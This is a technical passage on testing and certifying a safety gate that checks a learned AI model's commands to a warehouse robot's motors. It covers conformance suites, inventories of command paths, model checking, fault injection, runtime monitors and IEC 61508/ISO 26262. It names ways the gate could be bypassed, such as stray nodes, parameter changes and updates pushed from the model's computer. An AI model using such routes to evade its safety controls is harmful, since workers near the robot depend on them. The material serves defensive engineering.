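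A faulty test program can also hide a faulty gate. Gleirscher and Peleska therefore make mutants, which are copies of the supervisor's code with small deliberate errors, and run the suite on each. Every mutant must fail at least one test unless the error doesn't change its behaviour. They also propose a separate program to check that the suite contains every test the theory requires. Mutants would suit RCAN implementers, who write their own harnesses above Level 1, because a harness that calls an intentionally broken gate and still reports a pass must be wrong.

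The paper describes work in progress and generates its test suite with the H-method, which needs far fewer tests than the W-method. Vaandrager and Melse show that the H-method does not always detect the faults in their larger fault domain. This doesn't matter if someone has counted the states in the source code. A laboratory without access to the source code is better off with the longer W-method suite, which still offers some protection if the estimated number of states is wrong.

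### When more than one reply is correct

The W-method assumes that every input has one correct response. Specifications for whole robots often allow more than one. For example, RCAN's error codes allow two ways to refuse a command during an emergency stop, and messages over a network can arrive in different orders.

The Dutch computer scientist Jan Tretmans developed a definition of conformance for such systems, called input-output conformance or ioco. It uses traces, which are records of the inputs and outputs so far, in order. An implementation *i* conforms to a specification *s* if, after every trace *σ* of *s*, it can produce only outputs that *s* permits at that point. In symbols, out(*i* after *σ*) ⊆ out(*s* after *σ*) for every such *σ*.

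An implementation can conform without exhibiting every behavior the specification permits. If the specification requires a gate to reject a command with either of two error codes, a gate that always sends the same code conforms, but one that executes the command does not.

Under ioco, silence counts as an output. The tester waits for a set time and, if the gate sends nothing, records the silence in the trace. If silence did not count, a gate whose computer had crashed would conform, because it would never send a wrong output. The specification may permit silence while the gate waits for the operator, but not after an emergency stop, when the gate has to send "power off". If the waiting time is too short, the tester will fail a slow gate for being silent.

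The definition does not cover inputs that the specification leaves out. If the specification mentions no diagnostic command, an implementation may respond to one in any way and still conform. The W-method avoids this by requiring a reply to every input in every state, but only for the inputs on its list. A forgotten service port appears in neither the specification nor that list, so finding it requires a search of the robot's wiring and software.

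Huang and Peleska give the standard terms for judging a test suite. It is sound if every conforming implementation passes, exhaustive if every non-conforming implementation fails at least one test, and complete if it is both. Soundness is easy to achieve, since even a suite with no tests is sound. Exhaustiveness is harder, because a specification for a machine that runs all day permits traces of unlimited length, and a fault may appear after any of them. *Testing Pushdown Systems* (2021) studies a related trace-based definition for systems that use a stack as memory. It proves that there is exactly one complete suite, consisting of all the traces that would reveal a violation. This suite is usually infinite, and a laboratory runs only a finite selection from it.

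A gate that fails a sound suite therefore does not conform, but if it passes, the tester knows only that these particular tests found no fault. When the implementation can choose between outputs, each test has to run many times, because the implementation may produce the wrong output only rarely. RCAN's suite is not exhaustive, and it isn't sound either, because it conflicts with the specification over escalation.

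Ioco can be combined with a limit on the number of states, and Vaandrager and Melse list one such method among the earlier work. For a gate, it is simpler to make the gate deterministic and use the stronger theorem there, while keeping ioco for the rest of the robot. Huang and Peleska consider only deterministic machines because, they write, safety-critical control always requires determinism.

### Testing only the safety requirements

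A warehouse owner may not care whether the gate replies "busy" or "held" as long as it never moves the arm without permission. *Safety-Complete Test Suites* introduced suites that are guaranteed to find every safety violation but may miss harmless errors. Huang and Peleska extend the idea to individual requirements, each consisting of a state, an input and a set of acceptable outputs. In their example, a train is going too fast and the monitor should apply the service brakes. Applying the emergency brakes instead is acceptable because the train still slows down, even though the passengers will be uncomfortable, but releasing the brakes is unacceptable.

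The method was tried on the controller for the "fasten seat belt" and "return to seat" signs in an aircraft cabin. The controller has 24 states and nine inputs. One requirement is that if the cabin loses pressure, the seat belt signs must come on and the return-to-seat signs must go off, so that nobody is encouraged to leave the lavatory. A broader requirement also covers excessive altitude and the pilots' manual switch. The table compares the number of tests for each requirement with the number needed to prove full equivalence.

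| Extra states | Full equivalence | Broader requirement | Pressure loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 518 | 337 | 193 |
| 1 | 4,069 | 3,035 | 1,737 |
| 2 | 35,325 | 27,327 | 15,633 |

For pressure loss alone, the saving is between 56% and 63%. Most of it seems to come from leaving out the probes. The controller's previous state does not matter here because the signs must respond to pressure loss in the same way in every state. Generating the tests is also faster. With two extra states, the full suite took over two hours and the suite for pressure loss took less than a second.

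But the suites still grow about ninefold with each extra state. Running 518 tests is enough to prove full equivalence if the controller has no extra states, but not enough to prove even the pressure requirement if it has one. The shorter suite is most useful after a small change. If a programmer has modified only the code that handles pressure loss, a tester can use it to show that the pressure requirement still holds without running the full suite again.

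For the warehouse gate, a suite for the rule "an emergency stop cuts the power in every state" would be barely smaller. It still needs 21 sequences, each one input shorter, because the gate already needs only one probe and there is little to leave out.

These short suites are exhaustive but not complete. A controller that passes meets the requirement, but one that fails may have a fault unrelated to safety, because the tests still compare each reply with the exact expected one. Huang and Peleska also construct complete suites, which a program passes if and only if it meets the requirement. Unlike RCAN's emergency stop test, such a suite would not fail a robot that stood still but sent the wrong error code. In their small three-state example, the complete suite needs 16 tests instead of four. They recommend the shorter kind in practice, and this seems right for a safety function. A false alarm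 takes an engineer an afternoon, and it reveals a real error that somebody should probably fix anyway.

### Why the proof does not reach the model

The theorem holds for every sequence of the gate's six inputs, including any sequence the learned model could cause. Even if the model sends a thousand gated commands in a row or keeps repeating a refused command, the gate will respond as the table specifies.

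The same method is impractical for testing the model. Peleska (2008) points out that hardware limits make every system a finite state machine in principle, but one with far too many states for equivalence testing to be feasible in practice. This applies to neural networks too, and the number of possible inputs alone rules the method out. Suppose a model had no memory, and therefore only one state, and its only input was a camera image of 20 by 20 pixels, each either black or white. The W-method would have to try every possible image, and there are more than 10¹²⁰. The robot's real cameras have far more pixels and record in colour.

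Grouping the inputs does not help with a neural network. It works for the laser scanner because the gate's code contains the condition "less than 0.5 m", which an engineer can find and check. A neural network contains no such explicit condition to separate the pictures in which it will turn left from those in which it will turn right. It may turn different ways for two pictures that look identical to a person, so a test with one proves nothing about the other. Some models also choose their outputs partly at random, which violates the assumption of determinism.

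Even unlimited testing time would not be enough, because there is no table of correct outputs to compare the model with. The gate has a table with 24 cells. Nobody has written one for "put the blue tote on the conveyor", and if someone could, the learned model would be unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues similarly conclude that formal verification runs into severe problems of scale and specification when applied directly to large models. They recommend concentrating it on the components and interfaces whose correctness can be stated and checked.

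The proof also covers only part of the gate. The table starts from inputs that are already classified, such as "ordinary command" and "gated command", but the model sends only numbers for how far the hand should move. Other code has to work out whether the movement would take the arm into a bay where a worker has logged in. If that code misclassifies a reach into the bay as an ordinary command, the gate will execute it without asking the operator, as the table requires.

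## How can an implementer show that no command reaches the motors another way?

Rule 1 of the warehouse robot requires every motor command to pass through the gate. The tests and the proof for the gate cannot show that this rule holds, because both start when a command arrives at the gate. If a joystick program left over from development can also write to the motor drivers, a tester can send ten thousand commands through the gate and every test will still pass. To rule out other paths, the implementer needs evidence about how the robot is built as well as how it behaves.

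### An inventory of everything that can write to the motors

Many robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, a framework in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics. In a typical design, the navigation node publishes speeds on one topic. The gate reads them and publishes the approved speeds on a second topic, which the motor driver reads. Unless someone has turned on access control, any node can publish on any topic, so a node can bypass the gate by publishing directly on the second topic.

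ROS has tools that show which nodes are connected to which topics on a running robot. *ROS-related Robotic Systems Development with V-model-based Application of MeROS Metamodel* (2025) describes using them to compare the running system with its design. On the warehouse robot, the motor topic should have exactly one publisher, the gate. But the tools show only the nodes running at that moment, so they would probably miss a calibration program that runs once a month.

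An inventory made from the source code would include that program. *Modeling and Recovering Hierarchical Structural Architectures of ROS 2 Systems* (2026) uses language-model agents to reconstruct nodes, topics and connections from code and start-up files, and checks the results against experts' diagrams. The largest test case has about 14,000 lines of code. Such an inventory can miss a topic whose name the program builds at run time, so an implementer should make both inventories and explain every difference between them.

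The inventory should also list which users and nodes can change the gate's settings. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) explains that a user or another node can change a node's parameters while it runs. If the 0.5 m limit in rule 2 is a parameter, another node could set it to 0.05 m, and the gate would brake far too late even though every command still passed through it.

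ROS tools cannot detect anything outside ROS. The warehouse robot's motor controllers might have a service port, a way to load new firmware, and a built-in routine that moves the arm to find its zero position. Someone has to look for these in the wiring diagram and the manuals. Forgotten inputs can do harm. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) reports that an invalid message on the joystick topic of the Niryo One, a small robot arm, made the arm hit its own body.

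### Separation

An inventory of command paths is only as complete as the search that produced it. Running the model and the gate on separate computers can leave fewer paths to find. If the only data cable to the motor drivers comes from the gate's computer, no program on the model's computer can write to them directly, even if the inventory missed that program.

A tester can trace the cable and then switch off the gate's computer while the model keeps sending commands. If the wheels turn, there is another path to the motors. The tester should repeat the test with every other input on the inventory, since a service laptop, for example, may use a path that the model doesn't.

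An implementer can save money by running everything on one computer and using software to keep the parts apart, as Nesti and colleagues do with a hypervisor on their rover. The claim that no command bypasses the gate then depends on the hypervisor and its configuration, so the implementer must recheck it whenever either changes. Even with two computers, the gate's computer must not accept software updates from the model's computer, because a faulty or malicious update could remove the gate.

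Separate computers can also fail together if they share a power supply or a sensor. Benjumea and colleagues want the two halves of their Safe-ROS architecture to be independent, segregated and diverse, meaning built in different ways so that the same mistake is less likely to occur in both. Ideally, each half would have its own processor and sensors. In their prototype, the safety program uses Java and the navigation software uses Python and C++, but both run on the same hardware and use the same laser scanner. If that scanner froze and kept repeating a scan of an empty corridor, neither half would detect a barrel ahead. The warehouse robot is less vulnerable to this failure because its model uses cameras and its gate uses a laser scanner.

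### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code and settings without running them, so it can cover parts of a program that no test reaches. For rule 1, a tool can search for every instruction that writes to a motor driver and report any outside the gate.

It can also find connections that will fail. *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies* (2025) introduces QoS Guard, a tool that checks the settings for message delivery in ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, against 41 rules before anyone installs them. For example, a receiver that requires reliable delivery will not connect to a sender that offers only best effort. Such mismatches otherwise appear only once the programs try to communicate, and on a robot the lost message could be an order to stop.

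A clean report rules out only the mistakes a tool looks for. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024) identified 50 categories of configuration mistake. Tools available then partly covered 23 and did not cover the other 27. Newer tools have probably narrowed that gap, but an implementer should still state which mistakes its tool can find.

### Model checking

A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If a property fails, the checker usually produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Model checking is useful for robots because many programs run at once, and a fault may appear only when their messages arrive in an unusual order.

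*Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (2024) applies the UPPAAL model checker to ROS 2 messaging. In one example, the property "a message is never lost" was false. A gate that sends its stop order as a single ROS message may therefore be unsafe even if its own logic is correct. In another example, the checker took 53 minutes to confirm a speed limit linked to one sensor but only three seconds to refute a limit linked to another. The checker can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but a proof has to cover every reachable state.

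The result applies to the model, and it extends to the robot only if the model matches the running code closely enough. Two projects from November 2025 show how difficult it is to establish that match.

### Safe-ROS

Benjumea and colleagues built Safe-ROS for a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini that inspects nuclear sites. One subsystem drives the robot with standard ROS navigation packages. The other, the safety system, contains an agent, a small program written as explicit beliefs and plans. The agent's only plan is to order a stop if it believes an obstacle is too close, and to record the belief that it has stopped. A third program, the interceptor, acts as the gate. It forwards speeds from the navigation software to the motors unless the agent has ordered a stop, in which case it sends a speed of zero.

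They chose one safety requirement, the immediate stop for an obstacle within 5 cm. A tool called FRET turned a structured English version of it into temporal logic:

G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "at all times" and F means "at some point from now on". The formula replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because AJPF, the model checker Benjumea and colleagues used, does not support explicit time limits. A robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy the formula. They acknowledge this and leave real-time verification for future work.

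AJPF checks the agent program itself, so there is no separate model of the agent that could be wrong. But it replaces the laser scanner with generated beliefs, and it checks only that if the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The agent records the belief that it has stopped right after ordering the stop, even if the wheels are still turning.

The check itself may also have a gap. The paper prints an excerpt of the code that generates beliefs for AJPF, and this excerpt generates "stopped" at random but never "too close". If no other code supplies "too close", the formula is trivially true because the agent never has to react. The complete code may well supply it, and the project has published that code, so anyone who wants to rely on the result can check.

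The interceptor is a Python program, but the proof here covers only a model of it. Benjumea and colleagues rewrote its core logic by hand in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. They proved that the model sends zero speed while a stop is in force and otherwise forwards speeds unchanged. Only careful reading can show that the Python program matches the model.

The Dafny model and the Python program may already differ. According to the paper, the robot starts driving again when no new stop signals arrive. In the model, a stop stays in force until a message cancels it, and the agent code printed in the paper sends only stop messages. The Python program may contain a timeout that the model lacks. If so, the proof doesn't cover the interceptor that the robot uses. The model has only two states, so the W-method could compare the Python program with it in minutes, provided the tester adds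 waiting as an input to expose any timeout.

The proof by Benjumea and colleagues starts when a speed command arrives at the interceptor, so it does not show that other nodes cannot write to the motors. They did not verify the ROS communication software, the operating system or the Docker container that packages the software.

They first tested the whole system in a simulated nuclear waste store, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety system stopped the robot so often that they adjusted the navigation software to avoid risky routes, and the safety system still intervened several times. They then ran the real robot in a university laboratory among cones and barrels, moving some of them during the run. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold. These trials test everything from the laser to the wheels, which the proofs don't cover.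 But the paper gives neither the number of runs nor the stopping distances, so readers can't use it to estimate how often the robot would fail to stop.

### The RoboChart inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) verifies the design of a similar robot before any code exists. It uses RoboChart, a graphical notation for robot software. A RoboChart model consists of controllers that contain state machines, and a separate block that represents the hardware (Windsor and Cavalcanti, *RoboCert*). The diagrams have a precise mathematical meaning, so a model checker can analyse them.

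The hypothetical robot patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It has three controllers:

- The navigator issues movement commands and reads the radiation level.
- The safety wrapper forwards or suppresses those commands, along with any from an operator.
- The ground pilot carries out the approved commands.

The wrapper has three modes. In patrol mode the robot drives at full speed, in caution mode it slows down, and in emergency retrieval mode it stops and waits for someone to fetch it.

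In a RoboChart model, controllers communicate only through the connections in the diagram. If no connection leads around the wrapper to the ground pilot, the model has no bypass. On a real robot, the implementer would still need an inventory and separation to show that there is no bypass.

Abeywickrama and colleagues define these properties for a model checker called FDR4:

- The controller behaves deterministically and never gets stuck.
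- The robot visits the points in order.
- Each radiation reading leads to the right mode, and the speed changes at once.
- The wrapper ignores the operator and the navigator in the two hazardous modes.
- Emergency mode lasts until the mission ends.
- A low battery ends the mission.

The paper includes FDR4's results for the first property, which the wrapper passed after a search of 209 states. It also reports that the wrapper met its deadlines for changing mode and its operating constraints.

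One check requires the wrapper to command full speed after a "green" reading, low speed after "amber" and zero after "red". It compares only sequences of events, so a wrapper that did nothing after "red" would pass because it had produced no wrong event. The first property rules this out by requiring that the wrapper can always do something next, and after "red" the only action allowed is to command zero speed. The guarantee therefore depends on both checks.

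A second model checker, PRISM, calculates probabilities. Its model assumes a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, so the risk over four moves is at most about 4%. If the chance were 5% per move, the risk could reach about 19%. PRISM's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but someone has to measure the real chance per move.

The results feed an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whenever someone saves a change to the list of PRISM properties, a plug-in reruns PRISM and rebuilds the argument. The top claim is that the system satisfies all the listed properties, and each property has its own claim below that, with the formula and result attached. People still have to link the FDR4 results by hand.

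Automation keeps the argument up to date, but it can't check whether a formula matches its description. One property is described as checking that warning-level radiation always triggers caution mode, but the printed formula requires every mission to reach a state with both warning-level radiation and caution mode. At the assumed 8% chance of such radiation per move, fewer than three missions in ten would reach that state, so even a perfect wrapper would fail the check. A reviewer therefore has to read the formulas as well as their descriptions.

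All these proofs cover models of an illustrative scenario. The paper has no robot code to compare with the models, and the monitors planned to check the models' assumptions during operation do not exist yet. An implementer who starts from RoboChart would still have to show that the running code conforms to the model, as Gleirscher and Peleska do for their work cell.

### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose and observing what the robot does. It tests the real software, or at least a simulation of it, in conditions the designers may not have modelled.

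Zizyte and colleagues belonged to a team that had tested more than 25 robots and other autonomous systems over ten years. They replayed recorded messages with some values changed. Testers had traditionally checked only whether the software crashed, but a robot can exceed its speed limit while its software keeps running. Zizyte and colleagues therefore also checked invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. This was hard because most of the systems came without a testable safety specification. Only one commercial or military system, an unmanned ground vehicle, had a concrete one. Of the 27 bugs found in that vehicle, 22 showed up only in the invariant checks.

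Some of their bugs could easily occur in a gate. In several systems, a negative speed or the value "not a number" made the robot exceed the speed limit. A gate that blocks only values above 1 m/s would let both through. In ArduPilot, software for drones, the speed in each direction was within the limit but the combined speed was not. At 0.8 m/s forwards and 0.8 m/s sideways, a robot moves at 1.13 m/s. The team also reported that another robot's arm could hit the robot's own body. Nobody fixed the bug, and it later destroyed the robot's gripper or other hand tool during use.

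Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, apply fault injection to learned controllers. EAST stands for Embodied AI Safety Testing. Its eight faults are:

1. hiding the target object from the camera
2. deleting the target from the instruction
3. swapping two roles in the instruction
4. moving an object
5. changing an object's friction
6. overriding a gripper command
7. delaying an arm's commands
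8. releasing an object at the wrong moment during a handover

The experiments covered two controllers in six simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and passing a block from one arm to the other. They produced 14,728 records, including controls, replays and rejected test candidates.

For each test, EAST checks whether the fault took effect and whether the controller encountered the resulting hazard, broke a safety requirement, and finished the task. In the first experiment, all 1,600 injected faults took effect. The controllers broke a safety requirement in 699 runs, or 44%. In another 531 they encountered the hazard without a violation, and in the other 370 they failed the task without an observed violation. The mistimed handover led to a violation in all 200 of its runs, while the other faults did so in 34% to 43% of theirs.

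Tian and colleagues then gave EAST and two simpler methods 600 tests each. One simpler method chose permitted faults at random, and the other always used the first rule that applied. There were 74 possible combinations of task, controller and fault.

| | EAST | Random | First rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 515 | 546 | 600 |
| Safety violations | 182 | 197 | 248 |
| Task finished despite a violation | 82 | 93 | 106 |
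| Combinations with valid tests, per round | 63 | 53–59 | 12 |
| Distinct patterns of failure | 27 | 39 | 8 |

EAST covered the most combinations, but random selection found more distinct failures. A tester with a limited budget could reasonably use both.

The third row of the table shows why finishing a task doesn't prove that a robot acted safely. In one run, the instruction "place the container on the plate" became "place the plate on the container". The controller released the container in the wrong position, which counted as a safety violation, then corrected itself and finished the task. A test that checked only the final position would have recorded a success.

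The study also ran 600 tests without injecting faults and recorded no safety failures. This is little evidence of how safe the controllers normally are, because EAST's definition of a safety failure requires an injected hazard. All the results come from simulation, and Tian and colleagues caution that contact forces, sensors and timing can differ on real hardware.

EAST tests learned controllers with no gate between them and the motors. To test rule 1 on the warehouse robot, an implementer could crash the gate's program, delay its messages, or start a second program that sends speeds to the motor drivers. The robot should not move in any of these cases except to brake. The tester must also confirm that each fault took effect, as EAST does. If the second program had the wrong topic name, the robot would stand still because the motor drivers never received the commands, and the tester would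 wrongly record a pass.

Fault injection only shows how the robot responds to the faults that are injected, so a short list of faults gives weak evidence. The list should include attacks as well as accidents, because researchers have provoked unsafe behaviour in robots driven by language models.

### Monitoring in operation

An implementer can keep looking for other paths after the robot starts work. A small monitor on the motor cable can compare every command the drivers receive with the gate's list of approved commands. If the drivers receive a command that the gate never approved, there is another path, and the monitor can put the robot into its safe state. It can do the same if the gate's messages stop arriving on time. Zizyte and colleagues suggest treating a gap of three times the longest normal interval as suspicious when the specification sets no limit.

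Changes to the gate's settings also need monitoring. According to *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, ROS 2 publishes parameter changes on a special topic. A monitor could use that topic to raise an alarm if anyone changes the 0.5 m limit during a shift.

A monitor detects only the traffic on its own cable, and it can react to an unapproved command only after the drivers have received it. Even if it reacts as fast as the gate, the robot needs 0.43 m to stop from top speed. Motor drivers that accept only commands with a valid code from the gate would reject the unapproved command, provided no other program can obtain the key that generates the codes.

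## What do IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require beyond passing tests?

Testing the gate, searching for other paths to the motors and fitting a monitor give an implementer good evidence that the warehouse robot follows its four rules, but this would not be enough for certification under IEC 61508. An assessor would also want to know which hazards the rules are meant to control, how often the hardware will fail, how the engineers wrote the software, and who checked their work.

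IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions. Sector standards adapt it, including IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. A warehouse robot would normally come under the machinery standards, which also include ISO 13849. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next. The current edition of ISO 26262 is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), and ISO has a third edition in draft.

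### Starting from the hazard

IEC 61508 divides the work into a "safety lifecycle", which begins before anyone has designed the machine and ends when the owner scraps it. The draft of the new general part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps this structure. In outline, the maker has to:

1. define what the machine is and where it will work
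2. identify the hazards and estimate the risks
3. write safety requirements that reduce those risks
4. allocate the requirements to safety functions and to other measures, such as fences
5. design, build and install the safety functions
6. validate the result
7. control operation, repairs and changes until decommissioning

To claim conformity, the maker must show that it has met every relevant requirement and the objectives of every clause. IEC suggests doing this with a safety case, an assurance case for the machine in its intended surroundings. Test results are part of the evidence in the safety case.

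A hazard analysis comes before the rules that a conformance suite tests. The team starts with a hazard, such as the robot driving into a person, and works towards a rule. They have to consider who might be in the aisle and how they move, so they would probably notice that the 0.5 m in rule 2 is enough for racks but not for people walking towards the robot.

### Rating a collision with a worker

After identifying a hazard, the team decides how reliable the protection must be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function used often, each level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A function used less than once a year instead has a limit on how often it may fail when needed.

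| SIL | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures, in continuous use | Failures when needed, for rarely used functions | Comparable PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | b or c |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |

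The last column gives the ISO 13849 performance levels, which run from a (the lowest) to e. The scale stops at 10⁻⁹ because IEC considers that the limit of what a fairly complex system can currently achieve.

Suppose the warehouse's owner will accept one serious injury per robot every 10,000 years from a failure to brake, or one a century with 100 robots. Suppose one failure in ten causes a serious injury, because otherwise the worker steps aside or is only bruised. Each robot is then allowed one dangerous failure every 1,000 years. If it works 5,000 hours a year, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range.

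The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If every failure caused a serious injury, the limit would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the function would need SIL 3. If a thick foam bumper prevented nine in ten of the remaining serious injuries, the limit would rise to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and SIL 1 would be enough. In practice, allocation means dividing the risk reduction between the braking function and the bumper. IEC 61508 doesn't prescribe a SIL for any particular function, and the owner's figure of 10,000 years is a judgement about acceptable risk that can't be derived from tests.

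ISO 13849 uses a simpler method with three questions. A collision could cause a serious injury, people are often in the aisles, and they can usually get out of the way. Those answers give PL d, which matches SIL 2. If people could rarely get out of the way, the result would be PL e.

### Random failures and systematic faults

A relay can weld shut after years of normal use. IEC 61508 calls this a random hardware failure and requires engineers to calculate how often such failures will happen. For the warehouse robot's braking function, they would add up the dangerous failure rates of every part it depends on. If these are 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the scanner, 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the gate's computer and 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the brakes, the total is 7.2 × 10⁻⁷. That is within the SIL 2 range but more than three times the robot's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

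The engineers could add self-tests that stop the robot whenever they find a fault in the computer. Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of dangerous failures that such tests detect. At 90% coverage, the computer would contribute 0.6 × 10⁻⁷, bringing the total down to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The accuracy of this total depends on its inputs, and *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that some component failure rates come from past use while others are estimates.

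Conformance tests cannot replace this calculation. A thousand perfect braking tests this week would be little evidence of how the robot's relays will perform in six years. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that dangerous failures are rarer than 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the maker would need 15 million hours of operation without such a failure, which is about 1,700 years for one robot or 17 years for a hundred.

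Software doesn't wear out. If a programmer types 0.05 m instead of 0.5 m, every copy of the gate has the mistake from the first day. IEC 61508 calls such mistakes systematic faults, a category that also includes errors in the specification and the hardware design. According to IEC, the probability of the failures they cause "cannot in general be quantified". The standard controls these faults by setting requirements for how people work. Its software part contains tables of techniques, such as module testing, coding rules, static analysis and formal proof, and recommends them more strongly at higher SILs.

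An element developed in this way has a systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4. A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers calls it a "non-numerical quality" in *What do we know about software reliability?*. A part needs at least SC 3 to be used in a SIL 3 function, and the part with the lowest grade generally limits the whole function. If a programmer wrote the gate over a weekend and kept no records, the braking function would not qualify for SIL 2, even if the gate's self-tests brought the hardware total below the limit.

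The current software part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) also sets requirements for compilers, test tools and organisations that modify the software. A compiler can introduce a fault into a gate whose source code is correct. IEC's new draft also includes guidance on keeping programs on one computer from interfering with each other. This matters for designs like Nesti and colleagues' rover, where the neural network and the safe controller share a chip.

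The maker cannot be the only one to assess this work. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an independent person can assess a SIL 1 function, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. The draft also sets minimum levels of independence for verification, validation and audits. IEC 62061 now has similar requirements for verifying and validating software (IEC, 2026). IEC doesn't certify anything, so makers go to separate certification bodies.

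### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D. The team considers what could happen if a system malfunctions in a particular driving situation, and makes three judgements:

| Judgement | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the injury | S0: no injury | S3: life-threatening or fatal |
| Exposure to the situation | E0: incredibly unlikely | E4: high probability |
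| Controllability by the people involved | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

The combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives ASIL D. Each step down in any of the three lowers the rating by one level. Below ASIL A, the maker needs only ordinary quality management. A hazard rated S0, E0 or C0 needs no ASIL.

The ISO 26262 method also works for the same collision, even though the warehouse robot isn't a road vehicle. A robot that pins a worker against a rack could break the worker's leg, which is severe but probably survivable, so severity is S2. Workers are in the aisles every day, so exposure is E4. Most of them could step aside, so controllability is C2. Together, these classes are two steps below the maximum, which gives ASIL B. But a worker wearing ear defenders, with her back to the robot, has little chance of avoiding it, so controllability becomes C3 and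 the rating rises to ASIL C.

Controllability is hard to judge for any machine that drives itself. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found that the same hazard can have different ASILs at different levels of automation. A driver with both hands on the wheel can correct a steering fault that a driver reading a message might not notice.

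An ASIL cannot simply be converted into a SIL. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that IEC 61508 separates how much a risk must fall from how far people can trust the function that reduces it. ISO 26262 combines the two in the ASIL.

The team then writes a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the robot must not drive into a person". Each goal has the same ASIL as its hazard. *AD-EYE* (2019) describes how engineers refine such goals into functional requirements and then technical ones, and assign each requirement to a part of the design. They can assign a requirement to two sufficiently independent parts and lower the ASIL of each. The list of requirements can be long. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, derived 7 safety goals and 202 requirements for a throttle control system, using ISO 26262 and another method of hazard analysis. For hybrid cars, NHTSA derived 8 goals and 260 requirements.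 A reviewer can trace a requirement back up such a list to find out why it exists and what might happen if someone deletes it.

ISO 26262 also requires confirmation measures. These are reviews of the main safety documents, an audit of the process, and an assessment of whether the product achieves functional safety. The people doing them must be more independent at higher ASILs. According to *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), safety validation must also show that the safety goals are sufficient as well as achieved. The paper describes the standard's support for this step as too weak for complex systems in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance.

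ISO 26262 does not cover the mistake in rule 2. The standard deals with hazards from malfunctions, and ISO states that it does not address nominal performance. When the robot brakes at 0.5 m and still hits a walking worker, nothing has malfunctioned. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". A maker who used only ISO 26262 could therefore address relays and software faults thoroughly but treat the braking distance as out of scope.

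### Certifying a part before anyone knows the robot

A company that sells gates to many robot makers can't analyse the hazards of every robot. ISO 26262 has a procedure for this situation, the "safety element out of context". The developer writes down assumptions about the context in which the part will be used and develops the part to suit them. Whoever builds the part into a vehicle must check that the assumptions hold there. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) notes that if they don't, the new context requires an impact analysis.

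The warehouse gate's supplier might assume that the robot's brakes can stop it within 0.5 m. If a customer then installs the gate on a heavier robot with weaker brakes, the robot could hit a rack even though the gate triggers on time. The gate hasn't changed, but its certificate no longer supports the claim that the robot stops in time.

An element's settings are also part of its context. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that the developer should verify the element in every possible configuration or justify leaving some out. RCAN's suite tests its confidence gate with a minimum of 0.5, but owners can choose other values. The project's example sets a minimum that might block an emergency stop.

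*Certify the Uncertified* considers whether Jailhouse, a hypervisor not developed for vehicles, could qualify as such an element. Showing that programs in its separate compartments can't interfere with each other is only a starting point, and the paper describes certification as far from complete.

IEC 61508 has a similar arrangement for "compliant items", whose makers supply a safety manual stating their claims about the item and its conditions of use. IEC states that the standard does not assign a final SIL to part of a safety function. A supplier can describe a gate as suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, but whether the robot's braking function reaches SIL 2 also depends on the scanner, the brakes and the wiring.

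### RCAN's guidance on safety ratings

RCAN makes no claim that its tests amount to certification. In a draft guide for safety engineers, RCAN states that conformance "does not, by itself, constitute a safety-rated system". The guide classes a function as safety-relevant if its failure would make a dangerous event more likely:

| Function | Safety-relevant? |
|---|---|
| Stop on network loss | Yes |
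| Local safety checks that override remote commands | Yes |
| Priority for safety messages | Yes |
| Human approval of high-consequence actions | Yes |
| Confidence gates | Depends on the use |
| User roles | No |
| Logs | No |
| Record of the AI model used | No |

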